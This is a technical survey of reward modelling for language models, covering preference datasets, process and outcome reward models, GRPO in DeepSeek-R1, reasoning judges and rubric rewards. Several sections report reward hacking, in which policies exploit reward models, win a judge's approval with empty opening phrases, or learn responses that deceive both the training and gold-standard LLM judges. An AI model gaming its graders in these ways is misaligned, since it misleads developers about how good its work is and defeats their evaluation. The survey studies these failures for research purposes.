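Many open reward models learn from a few public datasets. UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all rated by GPT-4. NVIDIA's HelpSteer, from the same year, has about 37,000 responses that people rated on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. Its successor, HelpSteer2, has only about 10,000 pairs but more careful ratings. A 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0 on RewardBench in June 2024, the best result at the time. But in the Arena experiment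 by Frick and colleagues, the policy trained with that reward model finished last, just behind three others.

Liu and colleagues tried to combine careful checking with a very large dataset. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage ran eight times and produced about a million pairs:

1. Train a reward model on pairs that LLMs have labelled, and test it on pairs that people have verified.
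2. Search the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several LLMs label these new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples, and combine their answers.

The second stage used no people. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. Each of the millions of remaining pairs stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with this model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

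The main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter version also beat that model, averaging 75.2. The new models were also less affected by style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers, the 8-billion-parameter model was 86.5% accurate, compared with 54.0% for the earlier model.

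These gains depended on checking the data, not just on adding more of it. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version of the dataset did not improve on the starting data, but a model trained on 290,000 checked pairs beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with LLMs alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with people raised it by 2.3.

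The gain depended heavily on how those annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them use search engines, run code and consult other models raised it to 3.2. Most of the benefit came from checking the answers, which the quick comparisons in ordinary preference data leave out.

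Like an ensemble of reward models, the automatic filter misses errors that all its models share. The main results are also benchmark accuracies, which predict a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling better than its performance in PPO training.

### Searching for a reward model's errors

A fixed test finds only the errors that its designers thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find its own errors. To produce a good response with a low score, REFORM starts from a policy trained to give good responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks the one that lowers the reward model's score most, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To produce a bad response with a high score, it starts from a policy trained on flipped preferences and instead picks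 the token that raises the score most.

REFORM compares each new response with the original pair. The reward model has made an error if it scores a rewritten good response below the original bad one, or a rewritten bad response above the original good one. REFORM then adds the corrected pair to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. This enlarged the dataset by about 10%.

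Researchers tested 7-billion-parameter reward models on two safety datasets. Retraining made the models less sensitive on average to padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, though not to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so these small drops could be due to chance. Gemini also rated policies trained against the retrained reward models as less harmful.

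REFORM assumes that a response remains good when the search pushes its score down. Two LLM judges checked this on a sample, but nobody checked each new training pair. REFORM finds examples of errors but does not explain them.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for the explanation. Their method, Obj-Disco, describes what a reward model rewards as a short list of weighted objectives in plain English, such as conciseness. It builds the list one objective at a time:

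1. Find prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. Show an LLM how the policy's responses to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Keep the description that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Check that LLM judges score responses consistently on this objective and that the policy's scores on it follow a smooth trend.

Obj-Disco can find objectives that nobody thought to include, whereas the earlier sycophancy study worked from a fixed list of features. With popular open reward models, the objectives it found accounted for more than 90% of the reward behaviour. In a case study on safety training, it found that the policy was also learning to discuss illegal acts more freely, which other methods rarely detected.

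Obj-Disco uses LLM judges to score every objective, so the judges' biases can affect its list of objectives. It also needs copies of a policy saved throughout training, so a developer can use it to find out what a policy learned from a reward model in a trial run, but not to screen a reward model before any training.

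## The turn to answers that can be checked, 2021 to 2025

Better data and tests reduce a reward model's errors but don't remove them. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead. Researchers first used such checks to train reward models for mathematics. By 2025, many were training policies directly on the results and using learned rewards mainly where no checker existed.

### Learning to recognise a correct solution

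A language model writing out a solution rarely recovers from a mistake, so one wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model attempt each problem many times and trained a second network, called a verifier, to pick out a correct attempt. They used GPT-3 models and GSM8K, their own collection of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

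1. Fine-tune a model on the 7,500 training problems.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, and mark each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier to predict these marks.
4. For a new problem, generate 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

The verifier is a reward model, but its roughly 750,000 labels required no human judgements beyond the known answers. It improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter model, results improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that larger searches find more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which is overoptimisation by best-of-n. The labels were also imperfect, because solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning counted as correct.

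### Scoring steps or only answers

A verifier trained on final answers is called an outcome reward model, and one trained on a label for every step is called a process reward model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before that mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

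The policy generated 96 solutions for each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer. People then checked the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.

| How the policy was trained | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
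| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Step labels barely improved the final answers, but the policy rewarded only for right answers often reached them through bad reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the policy had to work out how many he uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

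The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model because it had learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with 85% of the human step labels but only 77% of the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

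In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a much larger difference on MATH, which has harder competition problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps and multiplied a solution's step scores to get its overall score. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of 500 test problems, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model.

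The two results are compatible. Lightman's team had about 80 times as many step labels, a stronger base model, and longer problems with more places to go wrong. A large pool of candidates also contains more wrong solutions that look right. Later experiments in *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used one method on both datasets, support the idea that difficulty matters. Across three policies, a process reward model beat an outcome reward model by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH.

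### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues produced theirs automatically. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had another language model finish the solution eight times from that point and used a program to check the answers. A hard label is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the fraction of answers that are right.

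The labels were good enough to improve training. PPO with a reward after every step raised Mistral-7B's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while PPO with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

However, these labels measure the chance of finishing correctly, which depends on the model that completes the solution as well as on the step. Suppose the model reaches the right answer from a given step 20% of the time. The chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.8^8, or 17%, so the step gets a hard label of 1 in 83% of cases. This is true whether the step is a correct one in a difficult problem or a mistake that the model sometimes corrects.

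Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from three sources and testing each model in two ways. In best-of-8, the model chose among eight solutions. In ProcessBench, it identified the first wrong step in a solution or indicated that there was none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

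| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reversed between the tests, and a simple majority vote beat all three in best-of-8, scoring 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so it can penalise a reward model for rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Such answers were common, and more common on harder problems. Earlier open process reward models failed to detect most of them. Four of those models each gave the last step the lowest score in over 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had shifted towards judging the answer.

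As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the sampled continuations and an LLM judge agreed on where the first error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt.

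### Rewards straight from the checker

In November 2024, Ai2's Tülu 3 team introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a checker supplies the reward. The team used it as the last stage of training, after fine-tuning and DPO, for mathematics and following precise instructions.

Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek used checkers on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which was trained from a base model with reinforcement learning alone. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with a reference or ran tests on code. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers, but the reasoning itself was not scored. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses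 grew much longer as the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computation and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but dropped them because of reward hacking and because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether a given step was correct.

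This seems to conflict with the 2022 results of Uesato and colleagues, where training against an outcome reward model gave better answers and better reasoning than training on final answers. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference, because a policy has far more opportunity to find a reward model's errors in a long run. Uesato and colleagues ran at most five rounds of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million in total, 20 times as many as InstructGPT's PPO run.

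### How GRPO works

R1-Zero's training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Junxiao Song of DeepSeek proposed and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO's value function is usually a network about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces its estimate with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt. R1-Zero wrote 16.
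2. The checker, or any other scorer, gives each response a reward.
3. The software computes each response's advantage, which is (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the optimiser makes PPO's clipped update.
5. The loss also includes the usual KL penalty.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Other groups of four give:

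| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every response matches the mean and the group provides no signal. The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no right answer and provide no signal. Training therefore needs problems that the policy solves only some of the time.

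With a checker as the scorer, GRPO needs only two networks, the policy and the reference model, while PPO with a reward model needs four. Guo and colleagues also argue that a value function is hard to learn for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. In their comparison on MATH, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less computing and less tuning.

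### What learned rewards still did in R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. To produce R1, the team added stages of fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning that combined checkers with two learned reward models. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3, and the safety model on responses marked safe or unsafe.

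The final stage raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The score on Arena-Hard, which also uses an LLM judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. That gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

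### What a checker misses

A checker can also be wrong. The websites that supplied many of R1's programming problems don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate new ones. The team removed tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that exposed incorrect submissions. Tests chosen this way catch mistakes that programmers have already made, but they may miss new kinds of mistakes that a policy makes during training.

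Checking the answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a wrong step in a solution with the right answer is reinforced as much as the correct steps around it. The risk is greatest when a guess has a good chance of being right. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

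Many tasks have no checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Programs can now check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but no program can tell whether an essay is good. Guo and colleagues called large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable checker an open challenge. From 2025, developers increasingly used judges with written rubrics for these tasks.

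### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues showed that a rising score does not prove that a model learned anything from its reward. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math with random or deliberately wrong rewards, and its accuracy still rose substantially. On 500 MATH problems, random rewards added about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from random or wrong rewards.

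A coin-flip reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so the improvement must have come from something else. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, arguing that the test problems were probably in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data and that further training helped the model recall the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

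*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to PPO-style clipping, which GRPO also uses. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the policy's responses are. The researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math's data did not include the problems they trained on, so leakage may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorised answers to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes what the paper sets out to show.

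These results weaken any claim that a new reward works if the evidence comes only from Qwen2.5-Math, though they don't show that correct rewards are useless. A convincing experiment needs a second family of models and a comparison run with random rewards.

### Process reward models in 2026

Researchers kept working on process reward models after DeepSeek dropped them, but paid more attention to limiting their influence on training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward, because policies can exploit their errors, and proposes having a verifier control step-level supervision within GRPO. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned model with a program that checks each step against formal rules. This works only when a program can express what the step requires.

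Other work uses step scores to find errors or guide a search. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies them to systems that answer questions by looking up documents. Its reward model writes a judgement of whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved passages. A search guided by these judgements produces preference pairs for training the policy. *BioPRM* (2026) checks laboratory protocols in biology step by step and also predicts the type of error.

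*LeanPRM* (2026) addresses the proofs that DeepSeek had to leave out. It labels proof steps by checking them mechanically with Lean instead of sampling continuations, then trains a model on those labels to check proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier is still a learned model, so it can make mistakes.

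## Reward models that reason before they score, 2024 to 2026

Many tasks have no checker, so developers still need learned scorers for them. A scalar reward model processes a response once, and its linear head turns the final internal state into a number, so it can't work through a calculation in writing before scoring. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes a judgement that ends with a verdict or grade that software can extract. From 2024, researchers trained generative reward models to reason before they score, and in 2026 DeepSeek replaced its scalar reward models with a generative one.

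### The probability of "Yes"

A generative reward model from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) caught an error that a scalar reward model missed in a model's solution to a school mathematics problem. In the problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to one streaming service for $10 and to two more that cost $10 each, less 20% for taking both. The solution counted only one of the two discounted services, so it gave a saving of $42 instead of $34. The scalar model scored it 0.999 out of 1, while the generative model worked through the steps and scored it 0.0015.

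The simplest version of their verifier is a language model fine-tuned to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with one word. The score is the probability of "Yes". This version did about as well as a scalar model or slightly better. Performance improved more when the verifier wrote out its reasoning, called a rationale, before giving a verdict. It does this 32 times, and the score is the average probability of "Yes".

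Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the rationales used to train the verifier on school mathematics. A rationale with bad reasoning can still reach the right verdict, because a guess is right half the time. The team therefore showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote, and then discarded rationales with wrong verdicts. The trained verifier works without seeing a correct solution.

The reasoning verifier's advantage over a scalar model grew with difficulty. After training only on school mathematics, it raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.1% on elementary questions and from 50% to 53.5% on abstract algebra. On competition problems, it matched the scalar model's performance with 5 candidate solutions instead of 32, but those 5 solutions required 160 rationales, so it did not save computation.

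### Reinforcement learning for judges

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier to imitate rationales. In spring 2025, three groups used reinforcement learning instead. The model can write any reasoning and is rewarded if its verdict matches the preference label. All three groups used GRPO, which reinforces reasoning that leads to correct verdicts, so nobody has to label the reasoning.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It judges in three steps:

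1. It writes principles, which are criteria suited to the prompt.
2. It writes a critique of each response against those principles.
3. It grades each response from 1 to 10.

The training reward is +1 if the best response gets the highest grade and −1 otherwise. An early test suggested that writing good principles was a skill worth training. On difficult chat questions, Gemma's accuracy was 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, of which the team kept only those that led to correct grades.

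DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses up to 32 times and add up the grades. This gives finer distinctions, because the total of 32 grades can be anywhere from 32 to 320. Repetition corrects random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a judge casts 33 independent votes on which of two responses is better, and each vote has a 40% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 12% of the time. If each vote has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 88% of the time. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a scalar reward model to predict which judgements were correct, and counted only the half it rated highest.

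*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model of the same name that compares two responses. It first classifies the prompt as reasoning or chat. For reasoning prompts, it solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. The team fine-tuned the model on about 8,700 judgements by stronger models, then ran reinforcement learning on 64,000 labelled pairs. Without the fine-tuning, the model tended to choose superficial criteria.

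In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model of the same name on pairs of responses that needed no human preference labels. For each of 17,000 chat prompts, a model wrote an altered version of the prompt and answered it, and that answer served as the rejected response to the original prompt. For each of 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected response was one with a wrong answer. To reduce position bias, the researchers rewarded one version of J1 only if it picked the right response with the pair shown in both orders. On a test of answers with known correctness, this raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter model judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%.

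Another version of J1 grades one response at a time, so the order of the responses can't affect the grades. The team trained it on the same pairs by having it grade the two responses separately and rewarding it if the chosen one got the higher grade. It ranked 53.8% of the test pairs correctly and gave both responses the same grade in 9.4%.

### Gains and costs

The table compares each judge with a scalar model on the average of its own team's benchmarks, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

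| Judge | Scalar model | Difference in points | Text per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Same base, 27B | +1.3 | One critique |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, filtered votes | Same base, 27B | +4.2 | 32 critiques |
| RM-R1 7B | Skywork 8B | −3.6 | Up to 8,192 tokens |
| RM-R1 32B | Skywork 27B | +7.7 | Up to 8,192 tokens |
| J1 8B | ArmoRM 8B | −1.1 | About 500 tokens |
| J1 70B | DeepSeek 27B | +2.1 | About 500 tokens |

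Small reasoning judges did worse than scalar models of similar size, and large ones did better. Most of these comparisons also differ in base model and training data. Only the DeepSeek team used the same base and nearly the same preference data for both kinds of model, and its average hides opposite results:

| Benchmark | Scalar | One judgement | 32 filtered judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
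| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| PPE, human votes from Arena | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, answers with known correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, which Frick and colleagues designed to predict how well a policy trained with a given reward model would perform. In their experiment, accuracy on Arena votes predicted this best, and RewardBench scores predicted it poorly. The evidence that DeepSeek-GRM would be better for training is therefore weaker than its average score suggests.

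To isolate the effect of reasoning, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data, one to reason before judging and one to judge immediately. The reasoning version averaged 81.2 and the other 77.4. The benefit of reasoning judges was clearest in mathematics. On RM-Bench, the best RM-R1 model judged 91.8% of mathematics comparisons correctly, compared with 71.4% for the best scalar model.

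A scalar reward model scores a response without generating text. If a judge had written 500 tokens about each of the 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training, it would have produced about 2.7 billion tokens, or 85 billion with 32 judgements per response. Developers can run the judge while the policy generates its next batch, which reduces waiting time but not computation. The DeepSeek team acknowledged that low efficiency held back the use of generative reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning.

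Written reasoning lets people inspect a judgement, but its errors can be easy to miss. Chen and colleagues present RM-R1's comparison of two lists of sickle-cell symptoms as an example of good judging. The model marked one list down partly for including vision loss, which it labelled untypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and doctors recognise vision problems as a symptom.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

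Most generative reward models compare two responses, but GRPO needs a score for each one. The usual solution is to compare every response with the same reference response and use the probability that the judge prefers it to the reference as the reward. This works badly when the judge reasons first. Once the judge has written that response A is better, the probability that it names A is close to 100%, whether A is slightly or far better. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had reported the same problem earlier.

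*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts wins instead. In the simplest version, the judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with each other, and each response's reward is the number of others it beats. Suppose four responses rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reference response falls between C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
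| GRPO advantage | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Wins within the group | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Unlike probabilities, win counts distinguish the top three responses during training. If the verdicts form a cycle, the software accepts the most lopsided results first and ignores later ones that contradict them, which is essentially the ranked-pairs voting rule.

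In the second version, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses from the reference model. The reward is the number of anchors the response beats.

When four responses in a group are compared with each other, any consistent ranking gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are almost identical or very different. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. Training on these counts gives trivial differences the same weight as large ones. Wins against anchors can reflect the size of a gap, because two similar responses will usually beat about the same number of anchors.

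Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models with 8 billion parameters on the same 40,500 comparisons, then used each to train a Llama policy of the same size. The table shows the results for a policy that reasons before it answers.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 41.2 |
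| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Generative, wins against anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 48.6 |

Scores rose on both AlpacaEval and MATH. An LLM judge scores AlpacaEval, so a policy could do well there by learning to write what LLM judges generally rate highly. That would not explain the gain on MATH, where answers are either right or wrong. The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret, because the generative models also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

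Anchors don't always save computation. For one prompt with 16 responses, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while comparing each response with 8 anchors takes 128, or 1,024 with 8 votes per comparison. Gains levelled off as the number of anchors grew, and very large anchor sets sometimes made results slightly worse.

### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek still used learned reward models for part of R1's training, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek now collects training data with rubrics, which are written grading criteria, and a generative reward model uses them to assess the policy's responses. The policy serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this made scoring robust and required only a small,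 varied set of human annotations. It published no comparison with a scalar model or a separate judge.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had used a similar method for Kimi K2 in 2025. K2 wrote several responses to an open-ended prompt, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the critic during training with results from tasks with checkable answers. The idea was that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics and code will also get better at judging other responses.

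The main argument for self-judging is that a fixed judge falls behind as the policy improves. A judge that shares the policy's parameters gains whatever knowledge and reasoning ability the policy gains. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed the evidence in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and found that a model's ability to judge is closely related to its ability to reason, especially in mathematics and coding. The shared judge also receives the policy's current responses throughout training, so it is less likely to have to score responses unlike any it has trained on.

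When a model judges its own answers, the judge has the same blind spots as the policy. If the model has learned a false claim, it may make the claim in an answer and then mark that answer as correct. Taking more votes doesn't correct such an error, and self-preference could add to the problem. Joint training creates a further risk, because an update that makes the judge more lenient also raises the policy's reward.

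Checkable tasks limit this drift by penalising wrong verdicts, but they cover only part of what the judge does. A judge that is right about algebra may not recognise a dull story or a misleading summary. In the earlier self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, responses more than doubled in length while performance in mathematics barely improved. That model was weaker and had no checker to correct its judging, so the result may not carry over to V4 or K2. Independent human evaluation during training would be the most direct test, but neither company has published one that isolates the effect of self-judging.

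### Judges that accept empty answers

Generative judges can also check answers that a simple program can't match against a reference. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used the judge's confidence in this decision as the reward in several subjects.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, describes a training run with an LLM judge that collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, such as a promise to work step by step, which the judge marked as correct. The team then tested ten responses that contained no answer, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. In the worst cases, judges marked one of these responses correct about 80% of the time. Strong commercial models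 also marked some of them correct.

Larger judges were not reliably safer, and in one model family the error rate rose again at the largest sizes. The researchers suspected that the largest models solved the problem themselves and compared their own solution, rather than the response, with the reference answer. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority vote did not help consistently either.

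Extra training data fixed the problem. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary examples almost never accepted the empty responses. This shows that developers can repair a known weakness with a modest amount of extra data, but the judge may have other weaknesses, which a policy may find during training.

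### Policies trained against reasoning judges

A judge that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't always produce a better policy. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with the verdict-probability reward from judges that didn't reason. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the policy scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval when the judge reasoned and 32.4 when it didn't. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the scores were 35.8 and 35.1. Reasoning made little difference to these scores. The method of turning verdicts into rewards mattered more. The team didn't test win counts with non-reasoning judges, so the experiment doesn't establish how much reasoning contributed to the better results.

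The experiment by Raychev and colleagues showed that overoptimisation remains possible with a reasoning judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Yixin Liu and colleagues directly compared judges that reason with judges that don't. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold standard, trained smaller judges on its preferences, and then trained policies against those judges. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges soon began reward hacking, scoring well with the training judge but poorly with the gold standard. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with both.

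But those policies had achieved their high scores by learning to write responses that deceived LLM judges. The same responses also did well on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge, so what the policies learned from training with reasoning judges worked on other judges too. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimisation because the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. When a policy's responses also deceive the gold standard, both scores rise, and comparing them does not reveal the overoptimisation.

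## Rubrics as rewards and how trained models exploit them, 2025 to 2026

The judge in DeepSeek-V4's training uses rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. A rubric replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with several narrow questions that a judge can answer yes or no. Developers can also see which criteria earned a response its reward, which a scalar reward model does not show. In 2025 researchers began training policies on rubric scores for tasks that had no automatic checker. By 2026 several groups had found that these scores could rise while the answers got worse.

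### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice. OpenAI and 262 doctors from 60 countries created its 5,000 conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation has its own rubric written by doctors, and National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total. A language model decides which criteria a response meets.

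Two months later Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same kind of scoring for training. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from reference answers. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The rubric gives the most weight to using the right formula and to recommending about 150 milliequivalents. It gives less to explaining why this is only part of the 780 that the formula yields. The reward is

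total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A checker that compares a final answer with the right one is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It also tried a version without the sum, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one grade from 1 to 10. This version did best, raising the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. Both figures are relative gains over a policy trained with a judge that graded responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

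A smaller experiment, which used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer it was based on. In all the rows that used a rubric, the judge gave one overall grade.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
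| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

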